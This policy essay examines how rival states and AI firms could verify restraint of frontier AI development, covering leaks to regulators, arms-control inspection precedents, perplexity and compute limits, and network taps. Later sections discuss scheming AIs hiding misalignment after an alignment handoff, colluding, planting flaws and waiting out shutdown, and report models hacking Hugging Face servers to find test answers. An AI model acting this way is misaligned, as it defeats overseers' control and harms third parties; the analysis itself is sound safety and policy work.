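A regulator can still grow too close to the companies it oversees, or lack people who understand their work. It also can't restrain companies abroad, which gives domestic companies an argument against regulation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) answers that American restraint would slow China somewhat too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. The paper suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation and then extend it into international coordination.

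### Why states have no such body

No government stands above the United States and China, so the two would have to create a regulator and staff it. Suppose an American company wants approval to train a more powerful model, and the regulator has to read the company's methods to judge the risk. Some of the staff are Chinese, or might secretly work for China. Carlsmith thinks the United States would naturally assume that everything they read would leak immediately. China would presumably assume the same about American staff.

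A leak would reduce the leader's advantage and could also shorten the agreement. Each side may suspect the other of running a hidden project on unmonitored chips. Better methods would let such a project do more with the same chips, so every approval could bring the project closer to a dangerous capability.

If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a hidden project with a hundredth of the computing power it needs now would succeed in about 53 months. If the international body grants three approvals, and a method that halves the requirement again leaks after each one, the wait falls by 24 months, to 29. This assumes the hidden project would not have found those methods by itself.

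The argument is weaker if spies are already stealing the best methods, because the body's staff would then have little to add to what the spies had taken. It also depends on how much a safety case has to reveal. A regulator could run some tests on a finished model without learning how the company built it. But Anthropic's argument that its models are not badly misaligned rests partly on how it trained them, and a regulator could hardly check that part without seeing the training.

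Carlsmith thinks leaks are more manageable for safety research than for safety cases, because countries could keep some of their research to themselves as long as each had to make a good safety case before proceeding. Leaks are also less of a problem if one coalition imposes restraint on its adversaries and gives them no role in approving the coalition's projects. That would give the coalition a great deal of power, which is one of Carlsmith's main worries about restraint.

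### Ways around the leak

The countries could share their secrets. Approval would then leak nothing new to the other side, and the rivals could compete on something other than algorithms. But the leading country would give up its advantage in algorithms, whereas a freeze would leave every country where it is. Carlsmith expects the leading country's security agencies to find that loss very hard to accept.

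The earlier race example shows why. With the rival's order worth 0.4, a country could expect 0.63 from mutual restraint, 0.50 if it built superintelligence first and 0.16 if its rival did. Suppose the leader would win an open race 80% of the time, which makes the race worth about 0.43 to it (0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.16). If it shares its methods and the agreement then collapses, the race is even and worth only 0.33. Sharing is therefore better than racing only if the agreement has more than about a one-in-three chance of lasting (0.10/0.30 ≈ 0.34). If the leader would win 95% of the time, the agreement needs a better than even chance of lasting. A simple freeze would not require this confidence, provided nobody cheated, because the leader would still have its original lead if the freeze collapsed.

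A pure halt avoids the leak because nobody applies for approval. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that is close to a pure halt. Carlsmith accepts that anything more complicated might be impossible at first, and that a halt could still be worthwhile if the danger were great enough. But it is probably harder to get countries to adopt a halt with no route to approval, and Carlsmith thinks such a halt would be hard to sustain for decades. It may also stop some of the alignment research it is meant to make time for.

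Carlsmith roughly estimates when waiting stops being worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for years, though maybe not for decades. A halt of a few years looks defensible on these figures, but somebody would eventually have to decide whether to restart, and would face the same question about secrets.

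Carlsmith says only that AI-assisted evaluation might help. A sealed AI inspector could replace neutral staff, since it need not retain what it reads. It would be most convincing in this role on factual questions, such as whether a training run exceeded a limit. It would be less convincing on approval to proceed, which requires judging whether a system that does not exist yet will be safe.

Arms control offers little precedent for that. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors told two Soviet missiles apart under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, but their different warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons. Experts on both sides could check these measurements against an objective standard.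 Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent, and that methods for examining a model's internals do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. If human experts disagree about whether a model is safe, a government that dislikes an AI inspector's verdict will not treat the matter as settled.

Each country's regulator could also read its own companies' safety cases, while a joint tool checked only narrower facts, such as whether a company had run a set of agreed tests. Secret methods would stay in their own country. But each government would have to accept the judgement of the other country's regulator, whose government wants its own companies to win.

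### Who inspected whom in earlier agreements

During a research sprint in April 2026, two teams used a database of arms control agreements from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to find out who does the inspecting. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues counted 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements made between 1959 and 2015. (The other team gives the number of agreements as 33.) The parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, or 95%, but in only 53% of those in multilateral agreements. Institutions do the inspecting in the other 47% or so, with 26% using a body created by the treaty and 21% an existing outside body.

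The INF Treaty shows that two rivals can monitor each other closely without a neutral body. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

The United States and China could therefore have good precedents for inspecting each other directly, without first finding a neutral inspector. This supports designs in which each side brings its own equipment to the other's data centres. The precedents are less useful for approval to proceed, because the inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for one kind of missile and were not asked to judge whether the factory's next missile would be safe to build.

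Institutions become more useful as more countries join an agreement. Fifty countries form 1,225 pairs, so arranging mutual inspections for every pair would be impractical. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. A US-China agreement that later admitted other countries might keep direct inspections between the two main rivals and use an institution for everyone else.

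Institutions also appear to matter when one country accuses another. They run only 21% of all mechanisms in the data, but nine of the 13 for challenge inspections, which follow a specific suspicion. Institutions tend to have access to wider areas, while parties that inspect each other tend to examine particular items in more depth. However, Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that countries have historically not invoked the right to a challenge inspection when the suspect had a great power as its patron. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation.

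An AI inspectorate would be harder to staff than the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put their inspectors' salaries at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspection rules would also need constant revision because AI changes every 6 to 24 months, whereas the 1997 rules for chemical weapons still largely work.

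The sample is too small and too selective to settle the choice between models. It contains about three mechanisms per agreement, and those in the same treaty share negotiators and politics, so the 99 mechanisms amount to far fewer than 99 independent cases. Even if the cases were independent, nine out of 13 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 42% to 87%.

The database also leaves out negotiations that failed. If some rivals wanted a neutral inspector, could not find one and gave up, the figures would overstate rivals' preference for direct inspection. A count of who inspects also does not show how often inspections caught cheating. The 95% figure is best read as evidence that two rivals can accept each other's inspectors, at least for weapons they can measure.

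### What rival firms have accepted

AI companies have begun to accept outside scrutiny, though mostly by choice. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX joined a White House accord, promising internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord is voluntary, although the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

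The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

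These auditors are less independent and less powerful than Carlsmith's regulator. A company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one, and a voluntary accord gives the auditor no power to stop a training run. The audits might still make regulation easier later, because companies and auditors would have to work out how an outsider can examine this work without exposing it.

METR has already examined several competitors. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing from publication that was important to its conclusions.

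A later study shows how hard it is to pass evidence on to competitors. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR confidential evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Competitors therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, much as a government would have to rely on a sealed inspector's verdict. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another assessor might have reached a different conclusion from it.

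A regulator could read the same evidence and also act on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for legislation that would move in this direction. They include required testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies with access like an employee's, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

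### A disputed yardstick

A speed limit needs a speedometer, and the companies do not agree on one. Perplexity, the yardstick that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed, is calculated from a model's loss in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Loss is the average penalty for its predictions, and a lower loss is better. Perplexity is the exponential of loss:

perplexity = e^(loss)

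Pachocki also published OpenAI's own record of this measure and acknowledged that it gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI's leaders then backed the measure on 30 November, but Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

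Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan compared four OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal score for general capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

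Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening its model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover make a similar point in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), noting that a very capable model could do without the letter Z. Suppose one text fragment in 500 contains a Z, and a company trains its model to treat those fragments as so unlikely that the loss on each rises by 250. The average loss then rises by 0.5, and perplexity by about 65% (e^0.5 ≈ 1.65). The model would be as useful as before for nearly everything, but would appear well within the limit.

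Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence of how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 23 months under the limit (16 to 34 months across that interval). Ivanov is unsure that the result would carry over, especially once a limit had pushed companies to concentrate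 on other kinds of progress. Larsen and colleagues think the limit would be good but less good than other ways of slowing down.

One of those ways is to limit how much computing power goes into making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work and publish the totals by purpose. In their example, a slowdown cuts capabilities research from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%. They judge that basic logs would not withstand determined cheating, but stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. Auditors would also need an agreed line between capabilities and safety research, which companies could easily dispute.

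Firms under one government could settle some of these arguments by letting a regulator decide. The regulator could keep a secret collection of text, run every firm's model on it and compare the loss per character. That would make the firms' scores comparable, though it would not stop a firm from manipulating them. The regulator could also impose several measures at once, even if each firm preferred the one on which it had the most room to grow. The United States and China would have the same disagreements about measures, but no one with the authority to impose an answer on both.

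### What rival states have accepted

After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

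US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Without a text, the two governments could later disagree about what they had promised, as Soviet and American negotiators did about the number of inspections.

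Such talks resemble what arms controllers call confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and recommend these measures as a nearer-term step. An incident channel could be useful even between governments that do not trust each other, because it would give them practice in explaining an alarming event before either accused the other. They would have to accept much less than they would with an inspection, since each side would still choose what to report.

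A broader group, including six countries (France and Canada among them) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them), signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call could help its members develop shared testing methods, but it cannot restrain a race between the United States and China.

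Biological weapons provide the most direct test of whether states might accept AI as a neutral verifier. The Biological Weapons Convention has had no agreed means of verification since the 1970s, and the last major attempt to create one failed in 2001. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* gives few details of the American plan but several reasons to expect resistance.

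Governments are unlikely to accept a verdict on their compliance from a system that cannot explain its reasoning. They would also want to know who operated the system, and some would probably reject one that appeared to belong to the United States or to a single company. These objections resemble China's suspicion of American chips, and calling the system neutral would not overcome them.

The data would be another problem. In 2025, 113 countries submitted voluntary reports on their biological activities, but 74 (65%) restricted access to them. An AI trained only on public reports would have reports from just 39 countries, and it might raise the most suspicions about the governments that had been most open. That would give the others a good reason to keep their reports restricted.

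The review suggests a more modest use, a voluntary one-year trial in which an AI would look for gaps and inconsistencies in public information without visiting any sites. Human analysts would treat its findings as leads, and a country could reply before anyone took a concern further. The review also cites scholars at the Carnegie Endowment who had technical doubts about the proposal but thought it could draw a historically reluctant United States back into talks on verification. By December 2025, the convention's members had got as far as draft reports recommending a new working group on compliance and verification.

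## How each kind of trust can be tested, and how its failure shows

The main reason to think rivals' acceptance is harder to secure than trust in an AI's motives is that politics is slow. Governments have spent decades without agreeing on how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, whereas a developer under pressure from competitors might decide on an alignment handoff in a few months. The main reason to think the opposite is that rivals can test a restraint tool by trying to beat it, while a scheming AI may pass every test its developer gives it.

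### How far AI labour speeds up politics

Carlsmith expects AI labour to help restraint less than it helps alignment research, because restraint depends on decisions by people and institutions. Suppose a deal needs two years of engineering and then two years of politics, while an alignment project needs four years of research. If AI labour makes technical work ten times as fast and politics no faster, the alignment project takes less than five months, but the deal still takes more than two years.

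This comparison makes alignment research look better than it should. People who don't trust their AIs have to understand the AIs' work before relying on it, and the *AI 2040* roadmap predicts that human understanding will become the bottleneck. Alignment research gets the full speed-up only when people stop checking the AIs' work, which is safe only if they can already trust the AIs' motives.

AI labour might also change what politicians want. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the *AI 2040* scenario, attributes the scenario's political will to AI advisers that grow out of today's forecasting tools. Voters, politicians and the media consult a wide range of these advisers, which argue convincingly for good policies. A forecaster can earn trust through predictions that come true within weeks, but nobody can check in time whether a pause will prevent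 a catastrophe. A scheming forecaster could be accurate for years and then mislead a government about the pause, so a government that accepts a deal on an AI's advice is trusting the AI's motives.

Political will can also grow without AI's help. Carlsmith calls it the first bottleneck but thinks it could change dramatically as people see more evidence of danger. He points out that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that the letter gave little specific justification for its claims but still judged some preparation warranted.

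### Consent that has to last

A government that accepts a tool can change its mind, especially under new leadership. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran under a new president, less than two and a half years after the deal took effect. START and its successor New START together lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026.

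If each of two governments had a 10% chance of leaving an AI agreement in any year, the agreement would have a 53% chance of lasting three years (0.9⁶) and a 12% chance of lasting ten (0.9²⁰). A developer doesn't have to renew a handoff every year, but that is partly because it may be unable to take one back. An agreement that collapses after three years still provides three years for safety research. Carlsmith thinks that a large coalition could probably hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power, and that these would be the most valuable years for alignment research.

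### How long the tools would take

Estimates of how soon restraint tools could be ready vary with the kind of tool.

| Source and date | Tool | Estimated time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Human inspections of data centres | Possible immediately |
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | A secure processor added beside existing AI chips | 1–2 years to develop, then about a year to produce and fit |
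| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Secure location checks built into new chips | At least 2 years |
| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Devices outside the chip, such as network taps | Perhaps as little as several months |
| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | New mechanisms inside AI chips | Several years |
| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Verified rules for all data-centre computing | A few years; rated verifiable after five years of serious effort |
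| Astral Codex Ten, July 2026 | The monitoring technology in *AI 2040* | 1–2 years |

The most recent estimate gives about as long a timeline as some of those from 2024. This is less surprising given how few people work on the problem. IFP's optimistic count was barely 50 worldwide, and it reported that most of the promising technologies had no working prototype. Harack and colleagues' forecast assumes political will, and without it they expect AI computing to remain largely unverifiable.

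Engineers have made some progress since those first estimates. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the hardware company Amodo, describes Amodo's pilot, which combines network taps with re-runs of AI workloads on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

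Cost may not be a serious obstacle for the simplest taps. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, April 2026) estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the data centre's upfront cost, or less than $1 million for a $10 billion site. Tapping the much faster links inside the site is harder and would probably have to start gradually.

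One rack is still very far from a working treaty. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) judged on 1 December that the tools were not ready to deploy. A week earlier, Chinese and Western researchers had jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on the possibilities and limits of such cooperation. Joint work of this kind could give both governments evidence they are willing to use, though neither has to accept its conclusions.

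### What rivals can test and developers cannot

The *AI 2040* roadmap notes that people could verify much of AIs' work on restraint tools directly, or test it in contests between attackers and defenders. It suggests that AIs could strengthen the protections on chips, find better ways to prove what a chip has computed, and search for hidden projects. A lab that suspected its AI of scheming could still have it design a network tap, because engineers and other AIs could check the design for flaws. Letting the same AI judge whether its successor was aligned would be far riskier.

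IFP proposes a large contest of this kind. Each team would get a small AI cluster, run real workloads on it and enter mock agreements with the other teams. Prizes would go to teams that cheated without getting caught and to teams that proved another had cheated. Teams that cheated could admit it afterwards, so the organisers would learn how many violations a tool had missed. If the tool caught all 40 violations in a contest, they could be 95% confident that it would miss no more than about 7% of similar ones (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). But a state with billions to spend might cheat in ways that no team had thought of.

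Developers can do something similar by deliberately training a model to have hidden goals and seeing whether auditors find them. But a model that became a schemer by accident might hide its goals differently. It could also choose when to misbehave, so 40 clean tests would not support the same calculation. A backdoor in a device could also stay inactive during tests. Rivals can reduce that danger by each installing their own equipment, but a developer that wants a full handoff has to rely on the AIs it has.

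Rivals can also often use physical access in place of missing technology, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) emphasises. According to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, published in March 2026, inspectors could start counting chips, checking them for tampering and installing cameras almost immediately. A developer cannot use access to make up for missing knowledge of an AI's motives, because it already has complete access to the AI and still can't read its goals. But rivals find more access harder to accept, so MIRI's alternative removes an engineering problem and makes the political one harder.

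Rivals have accepted close inspection without goodwill before. Under the INF Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors lived beside the other country's missile plants while both countries kept thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with widening the political options and eventually making the treaty possible. The inspections ended in 2001, and the treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile. Its inspections are a good precedent for rivals restraining AI, though missiles are much easier to count than computations. There is no comparable precedent for an alignment handoff.

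### When rivals refuse a tool

Suppose the United States proposes network taps in January, and China refuses them in March because it won't allow American devices in its data centres. Both governments know at once that the proposal has failed. They can try separate taps built by each side, human inspectors or a temporary shutdown, but they lose time while development continues.

If dangerous systems are 18 months away, each new proposal takes six months, and each has an independent 40% chance of acceptance, the two sides have a 78% chance of agreeing in time (1 − 0.6³). With six months left, they have a 40% chance. A government that wants to keep racing could keep asking for changes instead of refusing, which would use up the same time without giving its rival a clear reason to seek alternatives.

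If every proposal for restraint fails, the race continues, and developers have less time to examine their AIs before a handoff. A rival's refusal can therefore contribute to a failure of a developer's trust in the handoff.

### When a cheat beats a tool in secret

Suppose both countries accept the taps, but one hides 1.5% of its AI chips, the share that the *AI 2040* project expects a search to miss. The taps at the declared sites work perfectly and show nothing wrong. The cheating government and the people who run the hidden chips know about the failure, but the other country doesn't.

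A country may have years to detect a rival's hidden AI project. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a project with 1.5% of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in about four years. According to Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2040* estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) and gain a decisive advantage. If spies or whistleblowers had a 20% chance of exposing the project each year, the chance of exposure would be 59% within four years and 89% within ten.

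Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of rule. If someone exposes a secret project early, the victim can demand inspections, organise sanctions or resume its own development with far more chips than the project has. If nobody exposes it until it has succeeded, the victim may be unable to respond. A rushed project may also have built an AI that its own government cannot control.

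### When a handed-over AI proves misaligned

Suppose instead that a lab hands its alignment research to AIs that are scheming. Perhaps only the AIs know this, so there may be no human whistleblower. They also write the safety reports and train their successors, which lets them hide the problem and pass on their goals.

An incident in July 2026 suggests how long people can take to trace even conspicuous misbehaviour. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with some safeguards reduced. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, on 11 July. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that the intruders were its own models.

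The models were trying to find the answers to a test, and people at both companies could still intervene. But ten days passed between the break-in and OpenAI's confirmation. If AIs worked 30 times as fast as people after a handoff, they could do about ten months of human work in ten days.

A misaligned AI might carelessly reveal itself early, and the developer could then shut it down if people still controlled the computers and no copies had escaped. If the AI were careful, it would have reason to behave well until shutting it down no longer worked. The developer might then discover the mistake too late to fix it, and everyone else would suffer the consequences. A partial handoff is easier to reverse because people still do some of the work and keep some safeguards, but it provides less of the speed that makes a handoff attractive.

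### Where the two problems meet

An AI inspector requires both kinds of trust. It requires less trust in its motives than an AI in an alignment handoff does, because it answers narrow questions, keeps no memory and can work alongside a second inspector. But trust is hard to establish in both cases because nobody can reliably tell what goals a model has by examining it. A reliable method would help a developer decide whether to hand off and help rivals vet an inspector, provided the rivals could test the method themselves.

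Scheming could also damage a tool that contains no AI. If AIs write the software for a network tap, they might plant a flaw that neither government wanted. Both governments would have a reason to find that flaw, but a government might keep quiet about a flaw that only it could exploit.

Rivalry can make AIs easier to control. In the *AI 2040* scenario, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the most capable AIs do and report anything suspicious to people. A misaligned American AI would then have to fool or recruit a Chinese one. This works only if the AIs don't collude and rivals let each other's AIs see a great deal.

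Some forms of restraint avoid most of these difficulties. If two countries agree to switch off their largest data centres, each can use satellites and infrared sensors to look for sites that are still running. Neither has to accept a device from its rival or believe anything about an AI's goals, though small hidden sites would still be hard to detect.

A less drastic option is to limit how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. If the group writes 100,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, its output is about 200 kilobytes a second. With a limit ten times that, sending one full set of updates for a model with a trillion 16-bit weights would take more than eleven days, and ordinary training across many groups needs thousands of such exchanges. Inspectors would have to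 check the cables and watch the chips, but would not need to read any code. Newer training methods exchange data less often and can compress it, so the limit might have to be much tighter.

IFP warns that without better verification, governments could not separate dangerous AI development from the rest, so "pacing" it could come to mean pausing it. David (in Somerville) expects that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on simple tools such as inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to restart.
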